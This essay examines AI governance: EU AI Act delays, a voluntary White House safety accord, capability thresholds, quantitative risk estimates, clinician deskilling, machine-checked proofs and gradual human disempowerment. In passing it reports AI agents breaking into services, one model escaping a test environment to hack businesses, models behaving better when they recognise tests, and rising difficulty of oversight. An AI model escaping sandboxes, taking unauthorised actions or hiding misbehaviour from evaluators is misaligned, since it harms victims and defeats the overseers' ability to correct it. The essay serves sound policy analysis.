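| 2 December 2027 | rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
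| 2 August 2028 | rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The main problem was a lack of standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how a company should organise its quality management. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers also blame member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

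The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start. In Raposo (2026), *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time. The standards writers may need that time, because it is easier to specify how a company should keep its records than how accurate, robust or closely supervised an AI system has to be.

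The general-purpose rules could start earlier because they didn't depend on standards. The Commission has not requested any for these rules, and points developers to the code of practice instead. But following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

Another provision shows how closely the law still follows the regulation of ordinary products. A company that put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This rule makes sense for a product like a lift, but AI developers change their systems all the time, so they will either lose the exemption quickly or argue about which changes are significant.

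### Electricity had two kinds of rules

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most AI to the regulators of the sectors that use it. They argue that harm often depends on circumstances outside the model. A persuasive email can be used for marketing or phishing, and the model that writes it has no information about which the user intends, so making the model safer isn't enough to prevent the harm.

Electricity is the natural precedent. No government created a single agency for everything electricity might do, and a safety rule for the current itself could not have distinguished between its uses. American insurers, worried about fires, backed a laboratory that began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and a national wiring code followed in 1897. Railway inspectors dealt with electric trains and medical regulators with pacemakers.

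The precedent also supports the other side, because a model that thousands of companies share is more like the electrical grid than like a toaster. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched trees, a software fault silenced the alarms in a control room, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Safer appliances would not have prevented the blackout. Reliability standards for the American grid were voluntary at the time, and Congress made them enforceable two years later.

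The EU is now moving toward both sector-specific and central regulation of AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, AI in machinery will come mainly under machinery law, and the Commission must write the AI requirements by August 2028. The Commission's AI Office gains sole authority over many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, except where a specialised regulator is better placed. This division seems reasonable, because machinery inspectors know about machines and sector regulators have little reason to learn how a model behaves before someone builds it into a product.

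Some risks arise even earlier. The agents in July were being tested, so they were not in use in any sector. The AI Act may not have covered most of them either, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Thieves could also steal a model before its release. Regulators would have to supervise work inside the laboratory to address these risks.

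### The White House accord

A voluntary American agreement does cover AI development inside the laboratory. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and prevent it from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team is supposed to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

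Bank supervisors would recognise this arrangement, but they can punish a bank that neglects it, while the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praises the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

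In early December the companies agreed that each should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

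The order of these dates is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check it against. The company will also choose the auditor, much as banks chose their rating agencies before 2008. Avani Desai, who runs a company that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer, rightly asks who will audit the auditors in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*.

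The two approaches have nearly opposite weaknesses. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but is still waiting for most of the standards for high-risk systems. The American companies have promised to act within weeks, but face no set penalty if they don't. Under either approach, an auditor eventually has to judge whether a model is safe enough, which requires some measure of risk.

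### Four substitutes for a number

AI companies and governments currently use several substitutes for a summary risk metric.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | the size of the training run | better methods, and what the model can do |
| Capability threshold | whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing | whether anyone will do it, and how well defences work |
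| Benchmark index | general ability across many tests | harm of any kind |
| Expert probability | what informed people believe | usually any way to check it |

The research group Epoch AI publishes a benchmark index that combines many tests to put models on one scale. The index is useful for tracking progress and noticing if it speeds up. But a score might rise because a model gives better medical advice or because it is better at hacking, so a regulator who wants less risk can't simply aim for a lower score.

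Capability thresholds are the measure closest to the hazard. Leading companies use them in their safety frameworks, where they promise to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes three versions: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. The policies also specify who decides and what evidence they need.

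Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. The company already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

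A judgement like this determines which safeguards a model needs, but it provides no estimate of how far below the threshold the model is or how many deaths to expect from releasing it. A nuclear regulator can add up the core damage frequencies of 100 reactors to get the expected number of accidents, but nobody can calculate a total risk from six companies' statements that their models have not crossed a threshold, particularly when each company set its own.

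The safeguards that a threshold requires can also change. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. A company would understandably want this, since its own restraint achieves less if a rival is already selling the same capability. A nuclear reactor operator, by contrast, may not remove a cooling pump just because another plant has done so.

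Vague thresholds also make it harder for rivals to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the danger and would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to pay too little, so paying looks pointless.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

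To estimate risk from a model's abilities, an analyst has to describe how those abilities could lead to harm. Chin treats a model's ability to help make weapons as a hazard, the release of a weapon as an event, and the deaths as a consequence. Biological knowledge that helps somebody make a weapon might also help somebody develop a vaccine, so a high test score alone doesn't show how likely harm is. Chin observes that people who model AI risks put less emphasis on numbers than people in finance do.

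Some researchers have begun to estimate AI risk numerically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that used Cybench, a collection of tasks from hacking competitions. Experts looked at which tasks a model could solve and estimated how likely a real-world attacker would be to succeed with its help.

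*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a larger project by the non-profit SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks and broke each attack into steps. Experts estimated ranges for how a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. The project then combined thousands of random draws from those ranges to produce a range of possible results. It found that AI made attacks more effective, in ways that varied by type of attack.

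This approach resembles the event trees used in reactor risk analysis and has the same advantage of letting people see exactly where they disagree. Its inputs are weaker, because the estimates rest largely on opinion, and SaferAI obtained some of them from language models simulating experts.

### Five guesses multiplied together

A simple example shows how fast such opinions spread apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological attack using AI requires five things to happen in a given period:

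1. A group decides to attempt it.
2. The group gets past the model's safeguards.
3. The model's help is good enough to produce a working weapon.
4. The group gets the materials despite screening.
5. The police don't stop the group in time.

Experts put the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, between 0.1 and 0.5. These seemingly modest differences multiply across the five steps. If every step is at the low end, the overall probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If every step is at the high end, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 in 100, which is 3,125 times as high. A government that believed the higher figure would be reckless to allow the model's release, while one that believed the lower figure might reasonably deal with other problems first.

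The extremes require all five guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the totals lie between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 320, which is still a thirtyfold range. Real errors are probably not independent, because an expert who thinks terrorists are generally incompetent will give low figures for several steps.

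Research can narrow the range. Testers can attack the safeguards, scientists can check the model's instructions, and officials can place fake orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Suppose this work narrows the ranges for steps 2, 3 and 4 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

| What is known | Lowest total | Highest total | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps between 0.1 and 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 | 3,125 |
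| Three steps narrowed to 0.25–0.3 | 1 in 6,400 | about 1 in 150 | 43 |

Most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about whether a group will try and whether the police will stop it. Testing the model will not resolve either question. The group's decision may also depend on how good the model is, and the National Research Council found that the bioterrorism assessment failed to account for this kind of dependence. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, and a full assessment would have to add the others.

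### Whether better numbers will come

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There is no record of similar events or established theory from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so any estimate is an opinion expressed as a number. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at predicting events so rare that nobody can score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't want governments to justify restrictive policies with such figures.

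Other regimes also began without good numbers. American officials licensed power reactors for years before the first major risk assessment in 1975. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the assessment's summary after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Countries arrived at the Basel Committee's 8% capital requirement for banks by compromise rather than calculation. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate without saying how many degrees that meant, and they didn't agree on 2°C until 2010.

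This is a good argument against waiting for a reliable probability before regulating AI at all, but it does less to show that one will eventually arrive. The older regimes improved their numbers because pumps failed, borrowers defaulted and temperatures rose, and people could record all of these long before the worst case. AI misuse can provide similar data, since companies can record break-ins and losses and compare them with what models could do at the time. Regulators can therefore probably develop a measure for cyberattacks, given time and reports from companies.

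Regulators could start something similar for misaligned agents by asking every developer how many unauthorised actions its agents take per million tasks, with all developers using the same definition and kind of search. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows that a company can search its records on that scale. The resulting rates would be more useful than the cheating rates from staged tests, because they would come from real work.

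But part of the difficulty of measuring the risk of loss of control may be one of principle. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that models have become safer or that they have become better at hiding. Bank traders also learned to make value at risk look low, but the losses eventually exposed them. If an AI system's good record were false, people might discover this only when they lost control of the system. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Unless researchers find a way to check a model's aims without relying on its behaviour, this risk fails the condition of an agreed measure in a way that makes it different in kind from other managed technological risks.

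Even so, people have managed the risk of nuclear war for decades without agreeing on its annual probability. Negotiators counted warheads, a crude substitute much like counting the operations used to train a model, and agreed on what each side would do. Mengesha proposes a similar approach for AI. Developers, cloud companies, governments and operators of essential services would file plans in a public authority's registry, stating what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Even if they disagreed about the probability of a disaster, they could see beforehand whether anyone had planned to switch anything off.

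## The loss of human judges: medicine, mathematics and public institutions

A public registry of emergency plans is useful only if somebody can tell when an emergency has started. Reactor inspectors, bank supervisors and air crash investigators all make judgements of this kind, and the rules they enforce are based on the assumption that competent people will always be available to do so. AI could undermine this assumption without causing an accident, because people might rely on AI until they can no longer check its work, or institutions might stop needing human judgement. The best evidence on lost skills comes from medicine, where researchers can compare how the same doctors work with and without AI.

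### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, by about 8 percentage points.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards,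 the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused part of the drop. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried. The drop remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other possible cause.

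The study's figures give another reason for caution. On days with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is less than they had managed before without help. Doctors who had kept their skills should have done at least as well with the tool as they used to do without it. Part of the drop probably came from the patients or the workload, because otherwise doctors with an average of 27 years in the job would have lost more skill in three months than the AI could replace. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to cancer, did not change.

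The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI, but a Norwegian trial has since tested this with a better design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row below are comparable.

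| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse once the AI was removed, after adjusting for differences between patients. But the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal.

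The Polish doctors went on using AI every few days, while the Norwegians knew that theirs had been permanently removed. This may explain some of the difference, because a doctor who usually has AI help may look less carefully without having lost the skill. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors reading breast scans missed more cancers when they expected help from a computer.

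If lack of practice is the main problem, employers know how to deal with it. Airline pilots also get out of practice when the autopilot does most of the flying, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand more often. Hospitals could similarly schedule days without AI. They would find out whether this was working, since a laboratory can examine each growth and some missed growths later turn up as cancers.

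### Proofs that nobody has to understand

AI now produces correct mathematical results that very few mathematicians can follow. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later there was a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI published both versions the following week. A computer had therefore confirmed the proof within a day, when hardly any mathematician can have understood it.

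In Lean, the author must spell out every step of a proof. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one defines an even number as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), and that is twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from earlier lines and the rules of logic. It checks a proof of a hundred thousand lines just as thoroughly, including the steps that look obvious.

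Even before AI, human referees could not fully check some mathematical proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack oranges. The proof relied on so much computation that the referees stopped checking it after several years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade writing a version that computers could check, and finished in 2014.

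Mathematicians can check a proof in Lean without trusting its author, even if the author is an AI that may be acting strategically, because an invalid proof fails whether the error is deliberate or careless. They can also run a second kernel that somebody else wrote. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to make sure that the computer has checked what they meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a careless statement might be true only because of such a convention. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so Lean reduces the part that needs human judgement to an amount people can manage.

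On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. It used to be a good proxy because a person who solved a famous problem usually had to understand something new and could teach it to others, whereas a proof that one machine finds and another checks may teach nobody anything.

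This matters for judgement as well as for the pleasure of doing mathematics. Somebody has to choose the definitions and notice when a theorem is irrelevant, and people learn to do that by working through proofs. Fewer people may want to do that work. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), and about 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

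Safety regulators can borrow Lean's method only for questions they can define exactly. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of bugs. But nobody can write "this model will not help anyone do serious harm" in a form a computer could check, because the answer depends on what people do with the model. Even a proof about a machine depends on assumptions about the world. If Boeing's engineers had proved that a crack in a 737 would stop at the edge of a panel, the proof would have relied on their mistaken beliefs about the metal. Most judgements about safety therefore still need experienced people, and no proof checker can replace them if they leave.

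### Holding AI to account

The most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers also now get far less time to study a model before its release.

Courts would be affected too. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini breaking out of an outside company's test environment and hacking several businesses.

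Legal liability often depends on why somebody acted as well as what they did. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the act a crime, as the law and policy site Just Security explains, and prosecutors can prove that knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, but a court deciding whether its developer or user was at fault would still want to know whether the agent had misread its instructions, followed them or worked around them.

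After the July break-in, investigators could correct OpenAI's first account of the motive because the agents had written down their reasons. If a future system left a misleading record, or none that people could read, investigators might be unable to correct the company's first account. It would then be hard for victims to prove fault and for honest developers to show that they had been careful.

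Even a readable record is useful only if somebody keeps it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must preserve. In July, OpenAI destroyed the agents' earlier messages when it rebuilt a broken service. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees further gaps in liability for harm done by agents, especially for model developers.

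Legislators could close most of these gaps with ordinary rules. They could, for example, require companies to keep records for several years, or make developers liable for harm whether or not anyone can prove fault. Strict liability already applies to some dangerous activities and would reduce the need to know an agent's reasons. But a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets, and a court would still have to establish which system caused the harm.

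In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey human laws. They warn that lawless agents could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. Their proposal would make violations rarer if it worked, but someone would still have to be able to tell whether an agent was obeying the law or only appeared to be.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

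Doctors, mathematicians and courts could each lose some ability to judge while society as a whole stayed in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger loss, in which people keep their votes and bank accounts but gradually lose most of their influence over what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. Some reasons are visible, such as voting, consumer choice and strikes. They think a less visible reason may matter even more, which is that institutions have always needed people to function. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

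| System | Why it has needed people | How AI could weaken the need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | people do the work, and spend their wages on what others make | AI does the work, so less of the money reaches workers |
| Culture | ideas spread through people, and those that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI can create and spread ideas too |
| State | people pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and mostly obey the law willingly | AI firms provide the revenue, and AI systems do the policing and paperwork |

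Competition then gives companies and countries a reason to hand a little more over to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI decide, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. People also stop training for work that they expect AI to take, which makes it more necessary to hand that work over. The young mathematicians in the survey may be an early example.

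As the need for people shrinks, their deliberate influence weakens too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxes on people's work and spending supply 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it will probably negotiate. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and people supply only 10%, the same strike costs 5%, and the government can afford to wait it out even though people still have the same right to strike.

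AI may also be better than people at pursuing rewards that were already bad for society. Media companies earn money by keeping people looking at their screens, and a more capable system would find more effective ways to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both laws and advertising. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, the state can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, so they would have more at stake in its decisions and less power over them.

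In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but can't direct the economy or the government that supports them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Officials might still review decisions, but they would need more AI to understand them. In both outcomes, nobody could correct the systems that mattered, so people would have lost control even if every AI had done exactly what its owner asked. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone, and without the social collapse in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms.

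### Whether people would let it happen

The best historical evidence for this argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Governments that don't need to tax their citizens tend to listen to them less, and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. A country that protects its institutions before AI takes over much of the work might do equally well.

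Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Voters can therefore have a lot of influence without contributing labour. But pensioners are weaker evidence about a society in which hardly anyone works, since they can rely on officials, soldiers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves.

The economic figures don't yet show the process under way either. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all of both. That is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and the historical figures can't confirm or refute it.

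Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, challenges the argument on sociological grounds. He objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements, political conflict and people's refusal to use a technology. People also respond to what they expect, as depositors do in a bank run, so a public that expected to lose its influence to AI might revolt long before it lost any. Jedlička calls this kind of social break a social singularity. He argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

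Jedlička is right that people will push back, and the Fields medallists have already begun. His charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss attempts to resist and explain why these might backfire. The disagreement is about timing. Opposition works best while people can still stop the economy by refusing to work. If each step looks harmless or makes most people better off, people may not object strongly until their objections have lost much of their force. Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but a violent political conflict over AI would also be worrying, and it could leave governments less able to manage the other risks.

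### Experts, assistants and supervisors

People have long relied on experts whose work they can't check. Few patients could tell a good surgeon from a merely confident one by watching an operation. They trust surgeons because other surgeons train and examine them, hospitals record deaths, and lawyers sue when something goes wrong. So a society can be safe even if most of its members don't understand the details, as long as someone who does is free to object.

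AI could remove independent human judges. If the surgeon, the examiner and the expert witness all consult the same model, a patient who asks for a second opinion gets the same model's opinion again. Expertise without independence has failed before, as when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, raises similar concerns about police who use AI in their investigations. "Cognitive surrender" means letting a system do one's thinking. If a detective accepts an AI's suspect and a supervisor accepts the same AI's reasons, the supervisor has not independently checked the detective's judgement.

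AI can also make people better judges. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with its help, and Lean lets a mathematician rely on a proof that would take years to read. Both kinds of help are easy to check, since a doctor can look at the spot the AI has marked and Lean's kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it. An AI's summary of a thousand pages of safety evidence is much harder to check without reading the pages. METR and Redwood Research had this problem when they used one of the models under investigation to analyse the July transcripts. Regulators will benefit most if they ask AI for things they can check, such as a specific flaw in a safety case, and rely less on its overall verdict.

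In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards controlling AI. When factory machines took over much of the lifting and weaving, many workers moved to operating, monitoring and repairing them. Similarly, more jobs would consist of instructing AI systems and monitoring their work. Companies would have their own reason to employ people for this, because a badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. If this is right, institutions will still need people, and Kulveit's argument fails at its first step.

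The expectation is reasonable for the next several years, but relying on it for longer has two difficulties. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one of them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who only watches an automatic plant gradually loses the skill to run it, and then has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. The Polish study is weak evidence that doctors can lose skills in this way within months.

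The other difficulty is that human supervisors become harder to justify commercially as AI improves. If an AI makes 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, a supervisor who catches 80% of them prevents 40 and is well worth the salary. If a better AI makes one mistake in 1,000, the supervisor prevents less than one, and probably catches a smaller share because the work is boring. The company will be tempted to drop the job, though the remaining mistake may be the most serious. Regulators can require the job anyway, as aviation regulators require two pilots on large airliners, but they will have to resist companies that can show how rarely the supervisor helps.

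Experts losing skill through lack of practice is an ordinary problem, because more training and practice help. They stop helping if AI systems become so much more capable that even a well-practised expert can't tell a good decision from a bad one on a question that nobody can define formally. Gradual disempowerment would also defeat the usual method, since adding inspectors achieves little if institutions can ignore them without consequence. Either development would make gradual AI risk different in kind from other managed technological risks, and either could happen without any AI working against people. For now both are forecasts, and the medical evidence shows at most the beginnings of skill loss.

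Governments could watch for the rest by measuring AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Regulators could also test their own staff by deliberately repeating the Polish comparison. Every year, inspectors would handle a sample of cases without AI, some with planted errors. If they began to miss more of the errors, experienced colleagues would still have time to retrain them. This would cost far less than rebuilding a lost profession, but it could only test for errors that somebody still knew how to plant.
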